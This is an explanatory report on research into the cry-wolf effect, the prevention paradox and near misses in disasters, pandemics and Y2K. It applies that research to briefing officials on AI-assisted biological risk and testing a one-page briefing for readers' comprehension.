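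Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. About 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents believed false alarms were, but it did predict whether they took protective action. The published coefficient implies that where the ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18 per cent lower. Trainor and colleagues urge caution because they can't explain how a ratio that people don't perceive would change their behaviour.

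Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link. They ran four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents thought 39 per cent of warnings were false alarms, when the real figure for their counties was about 87 per cent. The real figure did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, but those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. False alarms mostly left people relieved and grateful, and made them no angrier than the warnings did. The real figure was high almost everywhere in the sample, so the surveys could not show much about places where false alarms are rare.

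In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team interviewed coastal residents (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*). About 42 per cent had left for Bertha and 60 per cent for Fran, the stronger storm, and 76 per cent had made the same choice both times. Few of those who said they would stay next time blamed the earlier alarms.

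Dow reports that officials lost significant credibility, to the point that residents no longer saw official advice as reliable or relevant to them. Between 15 and 18 per cent named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, and 6 to 8 per cent named the governor's office. The interviews took place only after both storms, so they can't show how much of the distrust existed beforehand.

### Why the results differ

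| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported action, within a month | Less action where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action, within a month | No significant link |
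| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported past action | No significant link |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Reported past action | Slightly more action where people perceived more |
| Dow | Two unneeded evacuations | Reported evacuation | Little effect on evacuation |

Studies that use the actual false alarm ratio are more likely to find an effect than studies that ask people how often alarms are false. Perceptions seem to be a poor measure. A survey of 640 students in Nebraska found that each extra point of perceived false alarms lowered the odds of sheltering by nearly 1 per cent, while Lim and colleagues found that it raised them by about the same amount. People who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take shelter more often, which would explain the rise even if false alarms don't encourage sheltering.

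Evidence on how people say they will respond is mixed. After a false alarm, 58 per cent of Lim and colleagues' respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 44 per cent said they would be more critical of it. However, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that false alarms weakened people's intention to respond by lowering their trust in the weather service. Missed tornadoes also lowered trust.

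The studies also differ in how often people hear warnings and how the warnings fail. A county in Lim and colleagues' surveys had about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and most were followed by no tornado. South Carolina had two evacuations in one summer, both for hurricanes that caused wind damage in the state. These were near misses, and residents could see that the danger had been real.

 There is not much data on rare disasters, so Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated them. In their model, a society's preparedness for floods is half memory of past floods and half trust in the warning system:

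preparedness = ½ × memory + ½ × trust

In Sawada and colleagues' model, memory of floods fades by 2.8 per cent a year, so half of it is gone after about 24 years without one. Trust rises by a fixed amount after each correct warning and falls by the same amount after each false alarm or missed flood. Memory and trust both stay high where floods are frequent. Where floods are rare, memory fades and forecasters get few chances to earn trust back, so the handling of warnings matters more. In one simulated run, several false alarms in a row increased the damage from a flood more than ten years later, even though forecasters had warned of it correctly. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their model of trust, so the simulation shows only what would follow if trust worked this way.

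Together, the studies suggest that false alarms have a modest effect on behaviour where they are very common, and can somewhat reduce trust in the source even where behaviour hardly changes.

### Fewer alarms or better ones

One way to reduce false alarms is to warn less often, but this means missing more real events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that between 2011 and 2015 the American false alarm ratio fell slightly, from 73 to 70 per cent, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of fell from 75 to 58 per cent.

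Another remedy is to give the probability. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, compared the two remedies in an experiment with 354 students, who decided on each of 60 simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so to keep expected costs lowest they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing reached 20 per cent. A computer advised them, and LeClerc varied how readily it recommended salting.

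| What students received | False alarm ratio | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature forecast only | none (no advice) | $1,084 |
| Advice to salt at a 20% chance of frost | 64% | $1,050 |
| Advice to salt at a 30% chance | 60% | $1,033 |
| Advice at 20%, plus the chance of frost | 64% | $991 |

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which students used forecasts to decide whether to spend imaginary money on salt. Raising the threshold for advising salt from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Adding the probability to the advice improved decisions and made students more likely to follow it. The highest false alarm ratio, 68 per cent, led to worse decisions. However, the experiment tested a narrow range of false alarm ratios, and students losing imaginary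 money have less reason to resent a forecaster than officials who have defended a policy in public.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experiment, found that flat recommendations are more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they convey false certainty. A forecast that combined a recommendation with probabilities kept most of the advantages of both. Explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation did not make up for leaving the figures out. Probabilities don't remove the problem, however. In *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers used probabilistic forecasts in experimental games, and those who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecast service.

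### Swine flu in 1976

None of these studies tested officials, who hear fewer warnings and have to answer for acting on them. The best account of officials after a false alarm is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a report that US health secretary Joseph Califano commissioned.

Early in 1976 several soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus, and one of them died after leaving his sickbed for a forced march. The virus appeared to be the same type that had caused the 1918–19 pandemic, Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population by December, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccinations began on 1 October. On 16 December the government suspended them because of evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and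 no pandemic occurred.

Experts had told Ford that a pandemic was a strong possibility of unknown probability. Almost all of them privately thought it was less likely than not, but the officials in charge were proud of refusing to put a number on it. In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that this left Ford stuck, because no news over the summer could give him a reason to change course while a pandemic remained possible. They also criticise David Sencer, head of the Centers for Disease Control, for combining the decision to make the vaccine, which was urgent, with the decision to give it to everyone, which could have waited for a second outbreak. They recommend asking in advance a question that one adviser had put to Sencer: what evidence would make us change course, and to what?

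The false alarm seems to have had little effect on the general public, although Neustadt and Fineberg note that nobody had good information on this. But it had a large effect on people in and around government, who remembered the programme as a "fiasco" or a "tragedy". The officials most involved were still visibly upset more than a year later.

Even so, the government acted on the next warning. In late January 1977 a different strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it also contained the suspended swine flu vaccine. Califano, who had been in office for less than two weeks, took expert advice and released the vaccine for people at high risk. The new warning was based on an outbreak that had already begun, and it called for a much smaller step. This is only one case, but it suggests that a false alarm need not stop officials from acting if the next request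 is narrower and better supported.

### A mild pandemic and a missed deadline

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was a near miss. The virus spread round the world, but The New Atlantis' *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* (2011) notes that it killed far fewer people than earlier pandemics. Critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of exaggerating. Two Canadian doctors quoted in Inside Story argued that it had quietly dropped the requirement that a pandemic cause severe disease, just before a virus appeared that met only the new definition. In the United States, Gerwin's *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (2012) found that the government's messages and the public's view of the vaccine diverged, despite officials' careful attention to the lessons of 1976.

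An independent committee chaired by Fineberg reviewed the WHO's response and reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. It did criticise the WHO's inconsistent descriptions of a pandemic and its decision to keep the names of its emergency advisers secret, which had fed suspicion. After acknowledging these mistakes, the committee warned that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic. COVID-19 confirmed this second warning nine years later, which shows that a careful and correct warning after a near miss can still fail to bring about enough preparation.

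Unlike Sencer, a US commission on weapons of mass destruction, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, put a date on its warning. In its report *World at Risk* (December 2008), the commission judged that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless governments acted decisively and urgently. It thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No terrorist attack of the kind it feared took place in that time.

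The condition makes the forecast hard to score, because its defenders can say that governments did act. The commission's own assessment counts against that defence. In January 2010 it gave the United States a failing grade for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. The forecast was also a probability, and a quiet five years does not disprove a probability slightly above one half. Suppose an official had been equally inclined to believe that the chance was 55 per cent and that it was 5 per cent. After five years with no attack, Bayes' rule gives:

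belief in the 55 per cent estimate = 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.95) = 32 per cent

After a quiet 2028, the official should trust the higher estimate less, but should not dismiss it. Anyone would learn far less from that quiet year about a forecast of 2 in 1,000. People who put a date and a substantial probability on a warning risk embarrassment, but they also let officials learn something from the outcome.

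### Whether this carries over to AI

People in tornado country can learn from experience how often warnings come true. Officials have heard only a few formal warnings about AI and biology, and hardly any can be checked yet, so they are more likely to judge a warning by its source. In Trainor and colleagues' study, people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, even after the researchers accounted for the county's actual false alarm ratio. Officials may therefore be more forgiving of a false alarm from a source they trust.

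AI companies start at a disadvantage because they sell the products they warn about. An official may already suspect that a warning is advertising for a powerful model, or an attempt to burden smaller rivals with rules. A false alarm would seem to confirm these suspicions. The 2009 review suggests that hiding the advisers' identities makes such suspicions worse. A briefer who relies on a company's evidence should disclose the company's commercial interest and look for an independent test of the evidence, much as South Carolina's residents checked the governor's advice against the Weather Channel.

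Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false positives under companies' safety policies erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while false negatives let harm build up unnoticed. Mengesha does not measure these effects, but the argument matches the criticism that followed in 2009.

The largest difference from weather is that the threat changes between warnings. Tornadoes next year will be much like tornadoes this year, so a poor record is a fair reason to discount the next warning. A wrong forecast about the models of 2025 is weak evidence of what the models of 2027 can do, but it is evidence about the method behind the forecast. People who expected high test scores to produce large gains in the laboratory were wrong in 2025, so officials should be sceptical of a new warning that rests on the same inference. They should judge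 a warning that rests on a new trial on its own merits. Briefers shouldn't rely too heavily on the argument that the technology has changed, since anyone can say that after a failed warning.

### Giving the second warning

The briefer should begin by quoting the earlier claim, with its date, probability and conditions. People tend to remember a warning that something could happen as a prediction that it would, and the briefer may be tempted to remember the claim as more tentative than it was. A claim made by someone else is still worth restating, because officials may not distinguish between the people who have warned them about AI.

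The briefer should next explain what happened, including any error and its cause. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from agencies can reduce scepticism, and LeClerc cites research on car warning systems in which drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. If the period the warning covered has not ended, the briefer should say so and not claim that the warning was right. If the briefer believes that nothing happened because people acted, that claim needs its own evidence.

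The briefer should then say what is new, and whether it is new evidence or a new reading of the old evidence. The warning should end with a probability or a range, if there is one, and the result that would lead the briefer to withdraw it. For uplift, the warning might read:

> Before the results of a 2025 trial came out, forecasters and specialists expected about 27 per cent of novices with AI to complete three core laboratory tasks, and 12 per cent of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5 and 7 per cent. The forecasts were too high partly because the AI models gave some wrong advice. Newer models no longer make several of those mistakes. We therefore think a repeat of the trial would probably show more benefit from AI, but we can't say how much more. If a larger trial with current models finds little or no benefit, we will withdraw this warning.

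Nobody has tested this wording on officials. It admits the error in the second sentence, before asking for anything. Some briefers will worry that this gives a sceptical official a reason to stop listening, but an official who already knows about the trial will be thinking of the error anyway, and one who learns of it later from somebody else would have more reason to distrust the briefer.

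## Explaining a precaution after nothing happened

Sometimes nothing happens after a warning because people acted on it. If a government requires safeguards on AI models and a year passes without an attack, the official who backed the rule will have to explain why it was worth the cost. Sceptics can say there was never any danger, and supporters can say the safeguards worked, but one year without an attack is almost no evidence for either claim.

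### Two meanings of "prevention paradox"

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the original prevention paradox in 1981. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains that many people at small risk may produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Suppose 1 million people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an illness, and 10,000 others each have a 2 in 100 chance. The large group would have about 1,000 cases and the small group about 200. A measure that halves everyone's risk would prevent about 500 cases in the large group, but 2,000 people would have to take part for each case prevented. Almost none of them would have fallen ill without the measure, so they may see little reason to take part.

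During the COVID-19 pandemic, the phrase "prevention paradox" took on its popular meaning, that successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed. This is easy to confuse with Rose's paradox, which holds even when everyone knows exactly how many cases a measure prevents. *COVID-19 – An Opportunity to Redesign Health Policy Thinking*, for instance, calls the undervaluing of hidden benefits a modern example of Rose's paradox.

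Both meanings apply to filters on AI models. Hardly any of the biologists who run into a filter would misuse a model, so nearly every refusal burdens a biologist without preventing any harm, much as Rose described. If the filters do stop an attack, people may never find out.

A self-defeating warning is a separate case, a forecast that leads people to prevent what it predicts. People may still understand afterwards why nothing happened, as when a crew turns the ship because the lookout has shouted. Prevention can also go unnoticed without any warning, as when an engineer quietly repairs a dam. To keep a warning from looking wrong after people have acted on it, the briefer can give two probabilities for the event, one if people act and one if they do nothing.

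### Whether voters reward prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in about 3,100 US counties, over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no significant effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

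Preparedness was still good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra dollar spent on it reduced damage by $7.37 within one election cycle and by about $15 in all. These figures are rough. Their standard error implies a range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first figure, and the second depends on how quickly flood defences and similar projects lose their value.

Relief won votes when it went to individuals, but collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, had no significant effect. Voters may therefore have been rewarding payments to themselves, which is a different problem from failing to notice successful prevention.

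Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent would do the reverse. They also asked respondents about hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In real referendums on disaster preparedness, voters approved 9 of 11 proposals (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all comparable referendums.

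Both studies can be right, because the survey told people about the spending, whereas voters in an election have to find out about it themselves. Officials who fear that the public will punish spending on prevention may be too pessimistic, but someone has to tell the public about the precaution. Support for preventing a large AI-assisted biological attack may also be weaker, because nobody has seen one, whereas most people have seen floods and a pandemic.

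### How caution fades

In *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes* (Meyer, 2012), 203 students and university staff played a computer game in which hurricanes approached their homes. They could buy protection before each storm, and some won money for keeping their losses and costs low. After each storm, the screen showed the damage they had suffered and what they would have suffered without protection.

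Players bought more protection after a loss and less after a storm that had cost them nothing, whether protection or luck had spared them. They were shown how much damage they had avoided, but this had no significant effect on their next purchase. When full protection was worth buying, they bought 44 per cent too little on average.

Meyer illustrates the process with a simple learning rule:

chance of protecting next year = 0.6 × chance this year + 0.4 × reinforcement

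If the reinforcement for buying protection is 1 after a storm but only 0.2 after a quiet year, a person's chance of buying it falls from 70 per cent to 50, 38 and then 31 per cent over three quiet years, although the risk of a storm stays the same. Similarly, new flood insurance policies in the United States rose by 53 per cent in the year after Hurricane Katrina and were back to their earlier level by 2008. Meyer points out that this drop could also be a sensible correction after people bought too much out of fear.

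This is discouraging for a briefer who hopes to defend a precaution by estimating the harm it prevented. Officials have more time and better records than the players did, but the estimate will probably need support from something they can observe. In Meyer's second experiment, improvements to the home were permanent, and players ended up much better protected, though still not well enough. A rule that stays in force until someone repeals it may therefore survive quiet years better than one that needs renewing. The draft threshold for the EU AI Office lapses after 18 months, but whether it continues depends on a new trial rather than on anyone's memory of the danger.

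Near misses can also reduce caution, as Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. In their first experiment, about 100 people decided whether to insure a new home against floods (ASIS International, *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations*, 2011). One group had no information about near misses, another learned of one the previous year, and a third learned of one in each of the past three seasons. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people who had heard about near misses chose less insurance, and some chose none. In a second experiment, people told of near misses were less willing to evacuate. Experts on risk behaved the same way as members of the public.

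However, people's response depends on how the near miss is described. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, seen as a disaster avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, seen as a disaster that almost happened. People who hear the second kind of account are more likely to take precautions. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that after a real near miss, residents thought the risk was lower but planned more precautions.

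If a company's filters fail and a tester happens to notice before anyone misuses the model, the briefer should explain that this was a near miss and that luck prevented the harm. But it would be dishonest to describe a year with no known attempts at misuse as a near miss.

### The year 2000 problem

In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. Engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent years finding and replacing the faulty code. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone. When the date came, most failures were minor, and some people decided the threat had been a hoax.

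Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less for Y2K and also had few serious problems. This seems to support critics of the heavier preparations, such as the economist John Quiggin, who later argued that for many systems it would have been enough to fix faults as they appeared. But these countries are not a true comparison group. They relied less on old custom-written software, so they had less to repair, and they benefited from corrections that international suppliers had already made.

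Tests on individual systems were better evidence. An engineer could set the clock on a copy of a system forward to 2000, see whether it failed, then repair it and repeat the test. A few faults that were missed also showed what could have gone wrong. One of them, at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. There is little doubt that some repairs were necessary, but people dispute how much of the $100 billion needed to be spent.

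### Germany in spring 2020

Germany banned events of more than 1,000 people from 9 March 2020. Schools and many shops closed the following week, and on 22 March the federal government limited physical contact with people outside the household. By late April hospitals were not overwhelmed and many Germans wanted the restrictions lifted. CodeBlue's *German Coronavirus Expert Moots Targeted Testing* (2020) quotes the virologist Christian Drosten as saying that the "prevention paradox" had set in. He complained that people looked at their own hospitals and not at New York or Spain.

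The timing leaves room for doubt about individual measures. According to *Spatial networks and the spread of COVID-19*, new infections rose from 152 in the eighth week of the year to a peak of 32,693 in the twelfth. The limits on contact began on the last day of that week, so they cannot be why new infections stopped rising. This makes it harder to credit them with ending the epidemic.

One explanation is that the earlier restrictions worked, and another is that people were already avoiding each other. *Predicting the SARS-CoV-2 effective reproduction number using bulk contact data* uses mobile phone records to show that average daily contacts fell from around 20 to around 9 by 27 March, with a visible drop in mid-March. We can't tell from these records whether people were obeying the restrictions or acting out of fear.

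*The common interests of health protection and the economy* reports that the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, fell well below 1 in April and followed the strictness of the measures with a two-week delay. The researchers attribute the fall to both the measures and people's own adjustments. Over a single wave, though, a rising curve and a falling one can easily appear related.

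Comparisons with other countries have a similar weakness. Germany had far fewer infections than most of Western Europe in 2020, but it also differed in other ways. *COVID-19 in Germany and China* notes that researchers have largely explained its lower death rate among known cases by early and broad testing, young first patients and a well-functioning health system. Drosten gave much of the credit to early testing. Spain's experience therefore shows what the virus could do, but not what would have happened in Germany if shops had stayed open.

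A better comparison is between Germany at different times. *Inferring the effect of interventions on COVID-19 transmission networks* estimates that after Germany lifted contact restrictions on 6 June, the epidemic grew exponentially again, but slowly, because people wore masks and still travelled about 20 per cent less than usual. In October travel returned to normal, people spent more time indoors, and cases rose fast. New restrictions in November brought the reproduction number back to about 1. This is fairly good evidence that reducing contact slowed the virus, but the season changed at the same time, and it is uncertain how much each measure added to what people would have done anyway.

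### What a quiet year shows

With AI and biology there are no daily case counts. In Righetti's model, a powerful future AI system without new safeguards raises the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.15 to about 1 per cent. Suppose the system exists and an official is equally inclined to believe that the safeguards work perfectly, leaving the risk at 0.15 per cent, or that they do nothing, leaving it at 1 per cent. After *n* quiet years, Bayes' rule gives:

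belief in the 1 per cent risk = 0.99ⁿ ÷ (0.99ⁿ + 0.9985ⁿ)

| Quiet years | Chance of this if the risk is 1% | Chance of this if the risk is 0.15% | Belief in the 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 50% |
| 1 | 99% | 99.85% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% | 48% |
| 50 | 61% | 93% | 39% |
| 100 | 37% | 86% | 30% |

One quiet year is almost equally likely under the higher risk and the lower one, so it should hardly change the official's belief. It would take about 350 quiet years for the evidence to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1. The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who thinks the AI system never raised the risk.

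An epidemic would be much more informative. It is nearly seven times as likely at the higher risk, so a single one would raise the official's belief in that risk from 50 to 87 per cent. Investigators would still have to find out whether AI had helped the attacker.

### Whether anything could prove the precaution wrong

No outcome can count against defenders of a precaution if they take an attack as evidence that the threat was real and a quiet year as evidence that prevention worked. They could defend a mistaken warning this way as easily as a correct one. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* uses the image of people who snap their fingers to keep elephants away when there are no elephants.

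The objection succeeds against anyone who presents the quiet year as proof. It fails if the briefer says beforehand which results would count against the precaution, and chooses results that researchers can obtain without waiting for an attack:

| Comparison | Result that would count against filters |
|---|---|
| Novices with unfiltered models and novices with only the internet | No clear gain from AI in a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate |
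| The same dangerous requests to a model with and without its filters | The filtered model gives nearly as much help |
| Filtered models and freely available ones | People can get the same help from models without filters |
| Ordinary researchers' requests before and after the filters | Refusals of harmless requests exceed a limit set in advance |

The 2025 trial was already a version of the first comparison. Hong and colleagues gave their participants models without safety classifiers, so these filters cannot explain the null result. If the classifiers had been on, the trial could not have shown whether they had held the novices back, as a supporter might say, or whether the models would not have helped the novices anyway, as a sceptic might.

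The result therefore somewhat weakens the case that filters were urgently needed for novices using mid-2025 models. Defenders of filters should acknowledge this, then explain that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling and that models have since improved. Switching off classifiers also leaves in place any refusals a model learned in training, so researchers would have to read the transcripts to see whether those refusals affected the result.

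A future trial could add a third group using filtered models. Suppose that 7 per cent of novices succeed with the internet, 20 per cent with unfiltered AI and 10 per cent with filtered AI. The filters would have removed about three-quarters of the 13 percentage points that AI added. By the standard formula, detecting the difference between 20 and 10 per cent would take about 200 people in each group. Filters that block only dangerous material may let through questions about a harmless virus, so a trial using one might be a poor test of them. Testers would then have to send dangerous requests to the filtered models and have specialists judge the answers, without anyone doing the laboratory work.

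At the end of a quiet year, the briefer could report the tests and leave the absence of an attack in the background. The test result below is invented:

> There was no known AI-assisted biological attack this year. We would have expected none with or without the filters, so this is not a reason to keep or drop them. In tests, the filters stopped 85 of 100 dangerous requests that the same model answered without them. We recommend keeping them for another year. We will recommend dropping them if a large trial finds that unfiltered models give novices little or no help, or if people can get the same help from models without filters.

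## Drafting and testing a one-page briefing

A one-page briefing for the official at the EU AI Office, written in December 2026, could read:

> 1. You need to decide by 31 January whether to tighten the guidance on AI safeguards now, pay for a second laboratory trial first, or leave the rules alone for a year.
> 2. In a trial in summer 2025, 4 of 77 novices using the AI models then available completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. So few succeeded that AI could have cut a novice's chance to a quarter of what it was, made no difference, or multiplied it by up to 2.6.
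> 3. Since then, models have scored higher on several written biology tests and stopped making some of the mistakes that misled people in the trial. They may therefore help novices more, but no trial has measured how much.
> 4. Forecasters and specialists put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage at about 2 in 1,000, including laboratory accidents. We have low confidence in this figure because it rests on judgment and half of the first estimates fell between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100. It does not show how much of the risk comes from AI.
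> 5. We would be more concerned if at least 10 of 77 novices with current models completed the same tasks in a new trial and clearly fewer did so without AI. We would be less concerned if a much larger trial found little or no benefit.
> 6. We will update this page when results from a new trial come out, or by 30 June 2027 at the latest.

The two dates are invented, and no regulator has adopted the threshold in line 5. Line 2 gives the registered result from Hong and colleagues, line 3 draws on the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, and line 4 uses the survey by Parry and colleagues. The briefing leaves out the virology scores because readers could mistake them for a forecast of uplift, and Righetti's risk estimate because that describes a future AI system. An official who leans towards safeguards will need a second page on how well they work and what they cost.

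### Two misleading drafts from the same evidence

The results in both of the following drafts are real. The first draft would reassure the official:

| Line | Reassuring draft | What makes it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You asked whether AI makes biological attacks easier. | This turns a choice between three options into a yes-or-no question, so "not proven" sounds like "do nothing". |
| 2 | The largest trial of its kind found no significant difference between novices with AI and novices without it. | "No significant difference" sounds like "no difference". The range and the date are missing, and so is the fact that the other group had the internet. |
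| 3 | Models do well on written tests, but this did not carry over to the laboratory. | "But" invites the reader to forget the scores. Nothing tells the reader that newer models have replaced the ones in the trial. |
| 4 | After seeing the result, forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak. | The line gives a direction and no level, and most of the forecasters did not lower their estimates. |
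| 5 | We will reconsider if investigators link AI to an attack. | Only a disaster could change the advice. |
| 6 | We will keep the matter under review. | Without a date, nobody has to look again. |

The alarming draft takes its fourth line from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 specialists and 22 forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when the specialists assumed that LLMs had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

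| Line | Alarming draft | What makes it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | You must decide how quickly to act against AI-assisted bioweapons. | The line assumes the answer, and it names a weapon that no trial has involved. |
| 2 | In a laboratory trial, novices with AI did better on 21 of 22 steps. | This counts one early lead many times, and slightly fewer people with AI finished the core tasks. |
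| 3 | The newest model scores almost three times as high as human experts on a virology test. | This is a written test, and SecureBio, which ran it, saw no step change in the model's biology skills. |
| 4 | Experts say AI could make a deadly epidemic five times as likely. | The starting point of 0.3 per cent is missing, and so is the condition. |
| 5 | If we wait for another trial, it may be too late. | This is a guess, and it tells the official that no evidence could change the advice. |
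| 6 | We will alert you as the threat grows. | The official will never expect an update that lowers the risk. |

The fivefold figure is not absurd, because models already beat individual experts on a similar test. Part of the condition may therefore have been met, and an honest version of line 4 would include this along with both percentages.

### Listening to people read

The person who wrote the page knows what each line should convey, and so is a poor judge of whether it does. The easiest test is a think-aloud reading, in which somebody says what they are thinking as they read the page. The tester explains nothing, notes where the reader pauses or goes back, and finally asks what the reader would tell their director. The readers should be officials from another department or staff who handle similar papers, because the official who will make the decision can see the page fresh only once.

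A handful of readers is enough to find common misreadings:

chance of seeing a misreading at least once = 1 − (1 − share of readers who make it)ⁿ

With six readers, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will make a misreading that three people in ten would make, but only a 47 per cent chance for one that one in ten would make. Six readers are too few to show how common a problem is.

Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, began with similar interviews. Seven people read the researchers' short summaries of a trial on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19, gave their first impressions, then answered questions about content, layout and language. The researchers revised the text, showed it to three more people and revised it again before starting their main experiment.

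### Questions fixed in advance

European Union law requires drug companies to consult patients about the leaflets in medicine packs. A guideline on these rules, available from the Kosovo Medicines Agency (2025), recommends testing the leaflet exactly as patients will receive it, including the colours and paper, and notes that testing reveals problems in a text but doesn't fix them. Romania's National Agency for Medicines (2010) gives an example of a pass mark in which 90 per cent of readers find the information and 90 per cent of those show that they understand it, which is 81 per cent of all readers. The same approach works for research results. In *Clinical Trial Results Summary for Laypersons*, Raynor tested a summary on members of the British public by checking 12 points of information, then revised it and tested it again.

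For the briefing, four questions would cover the main points. The tester should write them before anyone reads the page, along with the wrong answers that matter most:

| Question | Right answer | "Safe" error | "Imminent" error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the 2025 trial show about AI and novices? | Too few succeeded to tell whether AI helped | AI does not help them | AI clearly helps them |
| What do newer models' test scores show? | They may help novices more, but nobody has measured it | Nothing has changed since the trial | Novices can now do the work |
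| In how many of 1,000 years like 2028 would such an outbreak happen? | About 2 | None | About 200 |
| What would make the briefers more concerned? | A new trial in which AI clearly helps novices | Only an attack | Any new model |

The tester should count readers who wrongly conclude "safe" separately from those who wrongly conclude "imminent". If a quarter of readers make each error, the average level of concern will look about right even though half of them misread the briefing.

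The Romanian pass mark is probably too strict for questions about uncertainty. In the experiment by Holst and colleagues, only 53 per cent of those who read even the best version correctly answered how sure the evidence was. A more realistic standard might be two-thirds of readers answering each question correctly, with no more than one in ten making either error. Those numbers are arbitrary, but setting them before the test stops the tester from relaxing them afterwards.

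### What a failed test sounds like

| What readers say | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| "So AI doesn't help." | They took the counts in line 2 as proof of no effect. | Begin line 2 with "A 2025 trial was too small to show whether AI helps novices", then give the counts. |
| "So it's only a matter of time." | They took line 3 as a measured rise in risk. | Begin line 3 with "No trial has tested today's models". |
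| "So nobody knows anything." | They met uncertainty in three lines running. | Add what the evidence does show, that a benefit much above a doubling is unlikely for the 2025 models. |
| "So AI adds 2 in 1,000." | They missed the last sentence of line 4. | Put that sentence before the number. |

Correcting one error can cause the opposite one, so the revised page needs another test. That test needs new readers, because the first group has already seen the questions. Later updates that change only a date or a count probably don't need a new test. Likewise, under the guideline on leaflets, companies can use results from similar leaflets but are expected to hold a new consultation after significant changes.

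### Comparing versions at random

To find out which of two wordings works better, the tester has to assign readers to versions at random, because interviews can't show this. Holst and colleagues describe such a trial of instructions for a COVID-19 home test. When quarantine was the right choice, 33 per cent of people with the officially authorised instructions failed to quarantine, compared with 14 per cent of those with instructions that researchers had carefully pretested, a difference of 19 percentage points (95 per cent interval 6 to 31).

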